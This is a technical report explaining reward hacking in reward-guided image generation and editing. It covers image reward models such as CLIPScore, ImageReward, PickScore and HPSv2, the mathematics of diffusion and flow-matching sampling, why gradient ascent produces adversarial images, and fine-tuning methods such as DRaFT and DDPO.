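# Reward hacking in reward-guided image generation and editing, and the fidelity constraints meant to prevent it

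## Image rewards, image generators and the two things an edit must preserve

Reward-guided image generation methods steer an image generator with a scoring function. The generator is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture, usually one that fits a written prompt. The scoring function, or reward, takes a picture (often together with its prompt) and returns a number. The method changes the picture, or the process that makes it, to raise that number. Editing works the same way but starts from an existing image. For example, a user might edit a holiday photograph to raise its score for likeness to a Van Gogh painting.

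Reward hacking occurs when an image's reward score rises but the image gets no better. Colours turn lurid, extra limbs appear, or a fine pattern not found in photographs or paintings spreads over the image. Researchers try to prevent this with fidelity constraints, which keep the result close to either the generator's ordinary output or the image being edited. These two constraints preserve different things, so an edit can satisfy one and badly violate the other.

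### What the common rewards measure

Most of the common rewards began as networks for other jobs, such as grading captions or filtering datasets. They can steer an image because they are differentiable, which means we can compute the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. These rates form the gradient, and a small step along it raises the score. An existing network used this way is called an off-the-shelf differentiable reward.

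Many of these rewards rest on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training pulled the embeddings of true image–caption pairs together and pushed mismatched ones apart. Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, made a score out of it. For a caption with embedding $c$ and an image with embedding $v$,

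$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5\,\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings by 2.5. The observed cosines were never negative and mostly lay between 0 and 0.4, so this factor stretches them over roughly the range from 0 to 1. The metric was designed to grade machine-written captions of a given photograph. In one test it was run on FOIL, an existing dataset that pairs true captions with copies in which one noun phrase has been swapped for a wrong one (such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle"), and it gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. In image generation the caption is fixed and the image varies, so a test that varied only the captions gives little assurance that the score can reliably compare images.

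The LAION aesthetic predictor takes no text prompt, so it doesn't penalize an attractive image for showing the wrong subject. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model that uses an image's CLIP embedding to predict how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. Its training data consisted of ratings for about 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography site. Some deeper networks had slightly lower prediction error, but Schuhmann kept the linear version because its rankings looked best to his team. The predictor was built to select attractive images from a huge web collection, and one of the resulting subsets was used in training the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator.

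Three other rewards come directly from human choices between images made for the same prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, paid annotators to rate images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then to rank them. That gave 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. They then trained a network on top of BLIP, another vision-and-language model, with the loss

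$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_i) - f(T,x_j)\big),$$

where $T$ is the prompt, $x_i$ the better image, $x_j$ the worse one, $f$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better image pulls ahead. Only the difference between two scores enters it, so the score has no natural zero and no natural ceiling.

PickScore and HPSv2 use an equivalent loss on top of CLIP but are trained on different data. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where people typed their own prompts and picked between two results, and trained PickScore on 583,747 of these examples from 4,375 users. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices, covering images from nine generators and some real photographs. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits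 separate rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded pairs, because tastes differ.

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human judges who did not know what the user had in mind. Random guessing reached 56.8% under a scoring rule that gives half credit for some ties. HPSv2 reached 65.7% on ImageReward's test set, where one person agrees with another 65.3% of the time. The rewards therefore predict a person's preferences about as well as another person would, but these figures cover only images from ordinary generators, not images optimised for a high score. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes favours the prettier image even when it follows the prompt less closely.

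A classifier can also serve as a reward. The reward is the logit of the desired class, which is the raw score the classifier converts into a probability. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) turned horses into zebras by raising a class score. They needed a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure gives "imperceptible and meaningless modifications", according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

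Style calls for a different kind of score, since "more like this painting" is hard to put as a class or a caption. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, took a network trained to recognise objects and looked at its internal filters. Let $F^l_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$. The Gram matrix of that layer is

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}.$$

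If filter $i$ responds to yellow and filter $j$ to short curved strokes, $G^l_{ij}$ is large whenever yellow curved strokes are common in the picture, wherever they appear. Because the sum over positions discards the layout and keeps the texture, the distance between the Gram matrices of two images measures how much their styles differ. The negative of this distance works as a reward.

Object detectors and large multimodal language models supply further rewards, mostly for checking that the picture contains what the prompt asked for.

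### From noise to image, and back

The two main kinds of image generator, diffusion models and flow-matching models, both start from pure noise and remove it in dozens or more small steps. In this report, $x_t$ is the noisy state at time $t$, with $t=0$ for pure noise and $t=1$ for the finished image. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (Chang, Kim and Ye, 2025) uses the same numbering, but much of the diffusion literature counts the other way. In models such as Stable Diffusion, $x_t$ is a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The pretrained generator is the model before any reward is applied.

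To train a diffusion model, engineers take a real image $x_1$, mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_1 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and train a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ to predict the noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mixture and grows towards 1 as the image becomes clean. At each step of sampling, the model removes all the noise it predicts, which gives a provisional clean image, and then mixes back a smaller amount to reach the next state.

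That provisional image matters a great deal for reward guidance. Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy state, and the best single guess, in the sense of least squared error, is their average. This average is the posterior mean, and Tweedie's formula gives it exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1\mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

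where $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy states at time $t$. The proof is short. The density $p_t$ is an average, over all clean images, of Gaussians with centre $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_1$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$. Differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbb{E}[x_1\mid x_t]-x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t},$$

and rearranging gives the formula. The trained network supplies the unknown term, because $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)\approx-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. One evaluation of the network therefore yields the estimate

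$$\hat x_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,x_t-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Flow-matching models also generate images from noise, but their formulation is simpler. The model is trained on points along a straight line from a noise sample $x_0$ to a real image $x_1$, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and a network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$. Sampling solves $dx_t/dt=v_\theta(x_t,t)$ from noise to image. Since $x_1-x_t=(1-t)(x_1-x_0)$, the posterior mean of $x_1$ given $x_t$ is approximately $x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$.

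Early in sampling, the one-step estimate of the final image is blurred because it averages over many possible images. Xu and colleagues measured how this affects a reward by applying ImageReward to the estimate at each of 40 sampling steps. Up to about step 15, every image scored low, whether good or bad. Some good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores separated the images reliably only after step 30.

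Inversion runs the sampler backwards, from a photograph to the noisy states that lead to it. If the sampler adds no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise determines the final image, and the same equation can be followed in either direction. Diffusion models usually use DDIM inversion, named after the deterministic DDIM sampler. Running the sampler forwards again reproduces the photograph, up to numerical error, and an editing method applies its reward during this forward run. Inversion can stop before it reaches pure noise, which preserves more of the photograph but leaves less room to change it.

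### The gap between the score and the aim

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual definition, that reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward makes performance worse on the true objective. If $\hat r$ is the proxy and $r^*$ is the quality people care about, the optimiser moves from $x$ to $x'$ with $\hat r(x')>\hat r(x)$ but $r^*(x')<r^*(x)$. Cases where $r^*$ stays the same also count as reward hacking, since the score rises without any improvement in quality.

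The gap exists before any optimisation. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one free of artifacts and one with visible flaws such as broken geometry, and checked which image each of eight existing rewards scored higher. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance, and the LAION aesthetic predictor did so in 84, worse than chance. ImageReward did best, with 133 pairs right and 7 ties. A score that does not penalise a bent racket or a third arm does no harm when it ranks a few ordinary pictures, but under optimisation it does nothing to prevent those flaws.

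Nobody can compute $r^*$, so researchers approximate it by asking people or by checking the result with a held-out reward. A held-out reward measures a similar quality to the target reward, which is the one the method optimised, but was not itself optimised. The check fails if the two rewards share a weakness. For example, in 2019 Santurkar and colleagues generated images by raising a classifier's score. Their images got an Inception Score of 259 on the ImageNet collection, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images with confidence. But their images did worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. They scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the high Inception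 Score to the images being essentially adversarial examples, inputs optimised to move one classifier's output that often fool other classifiers as well.

### Three places for a reward to act

The most direct method changes the pixels by repeatedly taking a small step along the gradient of the reward at the current image, $x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x r(x)$. Gatys and colleagues made their stylised pictures by descending a loss in this way, starting from white noise. The method uses no generator, so apart from the reward and any distance limit the user adds, nothing in it represents what pictures normally look like.

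A reward can instead act on the sampling process while the generator's weights stay frozen. At each step the method computes the posterior mean, scores it, traces the gradient back to the noisy state and adds it to the generator's own direction:

$$dx_t=\big[v_\theta(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t} r(\hat x_1(x_t))\big]\,dt.$$

The guidance scale $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reward affects generation. Guidance evaluates the reward at the posterior mean because the common reward models were trained only on clean images. Classifier guidance, an older technique, instead trains its classifier on noisy states. Xu and colleagues point out that training on noisy states does not suit human preferences, because annotators need a finished image to judge.

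The third place to apply a reward is the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues' own method, ReFL, runs the sampler to a randomly chosen late step, scores a one-step estimate of the final image and backpropagates the gradient into the network. Reinforcement learning can train the weights without a reward gradient. In Flow-GRPO, the generator produces a group of images for one prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) surveys this method and its many successors. Pixel and sampling methods need extra computation for each image and leave the generator unchanged. Training on a reward takes much more computation at the start, and any reward flaw it exploits also affects later images.

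### Source fidelity and realism

Source fidelity is how far an edited image keeps the content and structure of the image it started from. Realism is how plausible the image is as a natural or well-made picture, whatever it started from; a competent oil painting counts as realistic in this sense. Suppose that someone edits a portrait so that the sitter smiles. Four things can happen:

| | Realistic | Not realistic |
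|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the source** | A good edit: the same person in the same room, smiling | A faithful image covered in artifacts: the same person and room under a film of coloured noise |
| **Loses the source** | A handsome picture of something else: a well-lit portrait of a smiling stranger | A ruined image: a distorted face in a dissolving room |

The top-left cell also requires that the sitter smile, because an unedited photograph is already faithful and realistic.

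An image generated from scratch has to look realistic and match the prompt. An edit has to meet both demands and also preserve the source, though the instruction or the target reward often takes the place of the prompt. Resemblance to the source is little evidence of realism, so it isn't a reliable general guard against reward hacking. Chang and colleagues had 42 people rate edits on a five-point scale, with separate questions about faithfulness to the source and quality. Plain gradient ascent on the pixels ranked second of five methods for faithfulness, at 3.37, but second from last for quality, at 2.53. Its typical failure is the one in the top-right cell.

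Two automatic measures of source fidelity recur throughout this literature. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a distance between deep features. It passes both images through a pretrained network, normalises the filter responses at each position, and compares them:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_l \frac{1}{M_l}\sum_k \big\|\,a_l\odot\big(\hat F^l_k(x)-\hat F^l_k(x')\big)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\hat F^l_k$ is the list of normalised responses at position $k$ of layer $l$, $M_l$ is the number of positions, and the weights $a_l$ come from fitting the distance to human judgments of similarity. A lower distance means the images are more similar. Unlike the Gram distance, LPIPS compares the images position by position before summing, so moving an object across the picture raises the distance. Chang and colleagues left LPIPS out of their style-transfer test because a change of style alters the image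 everywhere.

CLIP-I, a coarser measure than LPIPS, is the cosine similarity between the CLIP image embeddings of the source and edited images, $\cos(E(x),E(x'))$, and higher means closer. Each embedding is a single vector that summarizes the image's overall content, so CLIP-I can stay high when details change but the subject remains. Neither metric measures realism, and an editor that returns the source unchanged gets a perfect score on both (an LPIPS of 0 and a CLIP-I of 1), so a good score is informative only alongside the gain in the target reward.

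## Why following a reward's gradient produces adversarial images

An adversarial image has pixel values altered so that a network's score changes greatly while a person sees no corresponding change. People make such images to attack classifiers. Gradient ascent on a reward tends to produce them unintentionally, because each step pushes all of an image's hundreds of thousands of values in whichever direction raises the score.

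### Gradient ascent on the pixels

A 512×512 colour image has three values per pixel, or $d=786{,}432$ values in all. Scale them so that 0 is dark and 1 is bright. Each round of gradient ascent then has four steps:

1. The reward network computes the score $r(x)$ of the current image.
2. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the score back through every layer to the pixels. One backward pass gives all 786,432 derivatives $\partial r/\partial x_i$.
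3. The optimiser adds $\eta\,\partial r/\partial x_i$ to each value $x_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. It clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and the next round starts from the new image.

For a small change $\delta$, the score rises by about

$$r(x+\delta)-r(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta_i\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}.$$

This sum does not depend on whether the changes form an edge, a shadow or a speckle, so a faint speckle that matches the signs of the derivatives can raise the reward as much as a visible improvement.

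Pixel ascent uses no generator to keep the image realistic. The reward network can't do this either, because it was trained only on photographs and ordinary generator output, which leaves its scores for other images unconstrained. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared such networks to a Potemkin village that is convincing on naturally occurring data but plainly fake at points that the data almost never contain. Pixel ascent follows only the reward's gradient, so nothing keeps it away from those points.

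### The linear case

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave the standard explanation of why the changes can be so small. Consider a linear reward, $r(x)=w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and allow each value to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The best change adds $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative, so $\delta=\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and the score rises by

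$$w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

If every weight has the same size $m$, the rise is $\varepsilon m d$. It grows in proportion to the number of values $d$, while the largest change to any one value stays at $\varepsilon$.

Compare this with a random change of the same size, which adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ at each position on the toss of a coin. The contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero and their standard deviation is

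$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i^2}=\varepsilon m\sqrt d.$$

The aligned change therefore moves the score $\sqrt d$ times as far as a typical random one, which for our image is $\sqrt{786{,}432}\approx 887$ times as far. Suppose each weight has size 0.001 and $\varepsilon=1/255$, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The aligned change then raises the score by about 3.1, while the random change typically moves it by 0.0035, up or down equally often.

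With unequal weights the ratio is $\sum_i|w_i|/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is never more than $\sqrt d$. Weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero give a ratio of about 708. The ratio is small only when a few pixels dominate the score. If we measure a change by its Euclidean length, as plain gradient ascent does implicitly, the ratio is $\sqrt d$ for any weights. A gradient step of length $\rho$ gains $\rho\|w\|$, while a random step of that length typically gains or loses about $\rho\|w\|/\sqrt d$.

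This is why a reward can look reliable when we test it with noise and still fail under optimisation. The same factor applies to classifiers, where the relevant quantity is the length of the change needed to alter the predicted class. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived it for linear classifiers with random weights. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers non-linear classifiers whose class boundaries curve only slightly. It also covers searches confined to a random subspace of $k$ dimensions, where the shortest successful change is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as long as in an unrestricted search. Removing 99% of the dimensions at random therefore makes that change only about ten times as long, so a constraint on the search has to be severe or well chosen to help much.

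Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 per pixel gave a small neural network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those errors. People could still read the digits. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on digits with random noise of $\pm0.25$ per pixel, its error rate on adversarial digits was still 86.2%. Training on adversarial digits instead cut the rate to 17.9%. The linear calculation predicts the poor result for random noise, since a random change is nearly perpendicular to $w$ and so rarely resembles the changes that cause errors.

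Real rewards aren't linear. Many image networks are piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat facets. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its adversarial version lie on the same facet. They did not, and the line between them crossed significantly more facets than a line in a random direction. This refutes the literal form of the explanation, in which the slope stays constant from the original image to the adversarial one. But the $\sqrt d$ advantage only requires the slopes to hold roughly over one small step, and gradient ascent recomputes them at every round. The extra facets do matter for the usual proposed remedy, which is to make the reward smoother.

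### What averaging over noise does to the slope

A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

A change of length $\rho$ to the input can change the score by at most $L\rho$, where $L$ is the reward's Lipschitz constant. For the linear reward, $L=\|w\|$. When $L$ is small, tiny changes can't raise the score much, but an ordinary trained network may have a very large $L$.

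Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, showed that averaging over noise imposes such a limit even on a function that had none. They work with a loss $\ell$, which guidance tries to lower, so the reward is $-\ell$. Suppose that $\ell$ always lies between $-C$ and $C$ but may jump abruptly. Replace its value at each image by the average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$:

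$$\hat\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\ell(x+\tau z)\big].$$

Then $\hat\ell$ is Lipschitz with constant

$$L=C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\tau^2}}\approx\frac{0.8\,C}{\tau}.$$

The proof moves the derivative from $\ell$, which may not have one, to the Gaussian density, which always does. For any direction $u$ of length 1,

$$u\cdot\nabla\hat\ell(x)=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\tau z)\,(u\cdot z)\big]\le\frac C\tau\,\mathbb{E}\,|u\cdot z|=\frac C\tau\sqrt{\frac2\pi}.$$

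The last equality holds because $u\cdot z$ is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian variable. No smaller constant works in general, because a loss that jumps from $-C$ to $C$ across a flat boundary reaches this one exactly. Shen and colleagues also bound how fast the gradient of $\hat\ell$ can change. They give this bound as $2C/\tau$, but the integral in their proof equals $2C/\tau^2$.

The guarantee is weak for large images. Changing every value of a 512×512 image by one grey level moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt d/255\approx3.5$. Even when the noise is as large as the whole range from dark to bright ($\tau=1$), the bound allows this change to move the loss by $2.8\,C$, which is more than the $2C$ that the loss can move at all. The proposition therefore gives a reason to expect gentler slopes, but it doesn't rule out adversarial images.

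Averaging also can't fix a linear reward. The noise has mean zero, so the average of $w\cdot(x+\tau z)$ is $w\cdot x$, and the gradient doesn't change. (The proposition doesn't cover this case, because a linear reward has no upper limit.) Averaging helps only where the slope changes within the range of the noise, because slopes that point in different directions at nearby points then cancel. The many facets along adversarial directions suggest that real networks have many such slopes.

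### Three classifiers followed for a thousand steps

Shen and colleagues then compared the images produced by following the gradients of different classifiers. They started from an image with a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards a class, "cock" in one case and "goldfinch" in another, without a generator. They tested an adversarially robust classifier, trained to resist worst-case changes to its input; a classifier trained on noisy images, as in classifier guidance; and a standard ResNet-50 network trained on clean photographs. The noise-trained classifier also takes the noise level as an input, and they lowered that level from step to step.

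The robust classifier's gradients gave the most vivid picture of the bird. The noise-trained classifier's gradients also resembled the target class. The ResNet-50's gradients added up to no recognisable image, although each step followed the direction that raised its score for the class.

The comparison uses two bird classes judged by eye, and the networks differ in more than smoothness. The proposition also doesn't strictly apply to the noise-trained classifier, which is a separate network trained to label noisy images, not the clean classifier averaged over added noise. Still, the ordering agrees with Santurkar and colleagues' 2019 finding that only a robust classifier gave usable pictures. It also explains why pixel ascent did comparatively well for Chang and colleagues when their reward was a robust classifier.

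The problem persists when the gradient guides a generator. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to guide a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". They compared the classifier's loss at each sampling step with its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. In a successful run, the loss fluctuated early on and then fell quickly. In a failed run, the loss also reached a low level, but the image was wrong. Shen and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions about the shape of the loss, a suitable guidance step lowers the loss by a fixed fraction. This guarantee holds even when the resulting image is wrong, so a low guidance loss doesn't show whether the run has worked.

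Scoring images with a second network catches some of these failures. Shen and colleagues used one version of CLIP for guidance and a larger one to score the results, to reduce the risk of rewarding adversarial images. But two versions of CLIP may share weaknesses, and even networks trained differently can share them. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images of digits against their adversarially trained network, an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of them.

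### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, brought this reasoning to human-preference rewards. Their hypothesis is that such a reward tracks human preference best where it is locally flat, and that steep regions are where it and human preference part ways. They define the sharpness of a reward $r$ over a set of images as

$$S_1=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho}r(x+\delta)\Big],$$

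the average drop in score under the worst change of length less than $\rho$. Finding the worst change exactly is expensive, so they take a single step straight down the gradient:

$$S_1\approx\mathbb{E}_x\left[r(x)-r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)\right].$$

For small $\rho$, $S_1$ is close to $\rho$ times the gradient's average length, so it measures how steep the reward is around the images the generator currently produces. We can use it to follow one reward's sharpness over time. But multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies $S_1$ by ten, so we would need to put two rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

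When Kim and Sim later used the same downhill step in a remedy, a radius of $\rho=0.01$ worked best. If that radius is a Euclidean length on a 512×512 image with values from 0 to 1, it amounts to an average change of about 0.00001 per value. This is hundreds of times smaller than one grey level, so sharpness at that radius concerns changes too small to see.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* tested the hypothesis by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise HPSv2 while tracking sharpness and two held-out rewards, PickScore and ImageReward. The tuning method, DRaFT, backpropagates the reward's gradient through the last few sampling steps into the generator's weights. According to the paper's supplement, training ran for 2,500 iterations of 32 images each, and the gradient passed through only the last of the 50 sampling steps. Sharpness had a Pearson correlation of −0.802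 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. Squaring these values gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, about 64% and 45%.

In this experiment, the held-out rewards tended to be lower when HPSv2 was steeper around the generated images. This fits the hypothesis and suggests that sharpness could serve as a low-compute warning signal during training. But it doesn't establish that steepness caused the decline. If sharpness rises over successive stages of training while PickScore falls, the two will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. A correlation across training stages also doesn't show whether sharpness can identify the bad images within one batch.

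PickScore and ImageReward are also stand-ins for human judgment. Kim and Sim say the comparison is meaningful only if the rewards have complementary weaknesses, so that one can compensate for another. The choice of measure probably makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, since they report that the one-step form of $S_1$ correlated best with held-out performance among the versions they considered. Their study with 17 human raters compared images made with and without their remedy but didn't test the sharpness measure.

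Sharpness might also behave differently under other training methods. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that optimising only the late part of the sampling process significantly increased the rate of reward hacking, and one-step DRaFT optimises only that part.

### Errors in the pixels and errors in the values

A reward can also be smooth but measure the wrong thing. Take the average brightness of the image, $r(x)=\frac1d\sum_i x_i$. Every derivative equals $1/d$, the Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt d\approx0.001$, and averaging over noise changes nothing. Gradient ascent makes every pixel brighter until the picture is white. *MIRA* (2025) gives an example with a generator in the loop, where the prompt was for a black animal and the reward was brightness. After 50 steps of DNO, a method that optimises the generator's noise, the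 image was overly white and unrealistic.

Flipping the sign of half the brightness reward's weights at random produces a new reward with the same Lipschitz constant and sharpness. Ascent on the new reward adds speckle instead of a bright glow, so steepness alone is not enough to predict what a person will see.

A reward model has a pixel-level error when tiny, scattered changes to an image can raise its score because the reward's slope in those directions is unrelated to quality. It has a value error when it scores images by a wrong standard, such as always rating more saturated colour higher. Exploiting a value error takes a large, visible change, and the score rises steadily as the change grows.

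The preference rewards have value errors. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied nine reward models on inpainting, which means filling in a missing region of an image. For each prompt they generated several candidates, labelled the highest-scoring as preferred and the lowest-scoring as dispreferred, and trained the inpainting model on these pairs. This procedure, called direct preference optimization, never uses the reward's gradient with respect to the pixels, but biases still appeared. HPSv2 favoured bright, intricate and vivid images, while PickScore leaned towards dim, simple and muted ones. Tuning the inpainting model BrushNet on PickScore lowered its average HPSv2 score on one benchmark from 27.51 to 27.32.

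Whether such a bias does harm depends on the images the generator already makes. BrushNet's are already vibrant, and *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), the earlier version of that study, found that tuning it on HPSv2 made them too bright and unnaturally vivid. The same reward improved FLUX.1 Fill, whose images start out plainer. A preference for vivid colour is reasonable within the range of images the raters saw, but it becomes an error when the optimiser pushes images beyond that range.

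This makes Kim and Sim's correlation harder to interpret. A generator tuned on HPSv2 may drift towards vivid colour, and its PickScore would then fall because PickScore rewards different qualities, regardless of any change in fine detail. Some of the −0.802 could come from this difference between the two reward models.

Training a reward model differently can change which images it scores highly. *HPSv3* (2025) introduced a successor to HPSv2 and tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each of four rewards, again without using their pixel gradients. The generator tuned on HPSv3 had more natural colour saturation and fewer artifacts than the others, though that comparison comes from the reward's own developers. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that HPSv3 still makes errors, such as scoring a colour image higher when the prompt asked for black and white. The paper also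 reports that, in most cases, images made with sampler settings tuned on HPSv3 won more comparisons judged by HPSv3 but fewer judged by Gemini, a large multimodal model. The tuning didn't search over individual pixels, so adversarial speckle is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

Some value errors concern the people in the picture. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) optimised images on ImageReward or HPS, after which an automatic classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black subjects as White. Optimised images can mislead classifiers, but the two rewards also generally ranked images of White subjects highest when images differed mainly in race or gender presentation, so the preference existed before any optimisation.

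Smoothing the reward reduces pixel-level errors because it averages out slopes that change over tiny distances. It barely changes a preference for saturated colour, which varies slowly from one image to the next. A rough test for a suspicious gain in score is therefore to add a little noise to the optimised image and score it again. If the gain disappears, it probably came from a fine pattern. If it remains, the image may be better or the reward may be measuring the wrong quality, and distinguishing the two requires a person or another reward with different biases.

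Reward training can target both errors by perturbing the images. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward trained on about 5 million human votes, with random pixel noise and random shifts in brightness, contrast and saturation. The noise discourages sensitivity to fine patterns, and the colour shifts make saturation a less reliable cue for the network to learn. The full training recipe still adds a separate penalty for the reward hacking that its developers had observed.

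## What generators trained on a reward learn to exploit

Gradient ascent on the pixels can reach any image, including speckle that no generator would produce. Training on a reward instead changes the generator's weights, so it can exploit the reward only through images the altered generator can make, which often makes the exploits easier to see. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, took their reward from a ResNet-50 classifier, the kind of network whose gradients produced no recognisable bird in pixel ascent. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that the classifier would label its pictures of bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures.

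### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

Clark and colleagues introduced DRaFT, which in its full form sends the reward's gradient back from the finished image through every sampling step. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the state after step $k$ of $N$ and $\theta$ for the weights. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta r=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x^{(N)}}\,\frac{\partial x^{(N)}}{\partial x^{(k)}}\,\frac{\partial x^{(k)}}{\partial\theta}.$$

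The last factor is the direct effect of the weights at step $k$. The middle factor describes how a change at step $k$ affects the finished image. It is a product of $N-k$ matrices, one for each remaining step, so it can grow very large when many steps remain.

Clark and colleagues found that the gradients exploded as they backpropagated through more steps. Their variant DRaFT-K keeps only the gradient terms from the last $K$ steps, which raised the reward further and saved computation. Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average HPSv2 score of 0.2695. Training through all 50 steps raised it to 0.3033, and training through only the last step raised it to 0.3467. To save memory, they trained LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the original network's frozen weights.

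DRaFT always scores a finished image, whereas ReFL scores the posterior mean. AlignProp, a related method, also sends the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps.

### Learning from the score alone

DDPO, a reinforcement learning method from 2023, treats each sampling step as a random choice and makes the choices that led to high-scoring images more likely. If $p_\theta(x^{(k)}\mid x^{(k-1)})$ is the probability density of a step, then

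$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x^{(N)})\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x^{(k)}\mid x^{(k-1)})\Big].$$

This follows from applying the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ to the density of the whole sequence of steps, which is the product of the individual steps' densities. The reward appears on the right-hand side only as a number, so the method doesn't require the reward's derivative. Each step is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean the network computes. When an image scores well, the update moves that mean towards the sampled step.

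A flow-matching sampler is deterministic, so it has no random steps to reinforce. Flow-GRPO adds noise to each step to create some. It then gives image $i$ in each prompt's group of $G$ images the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

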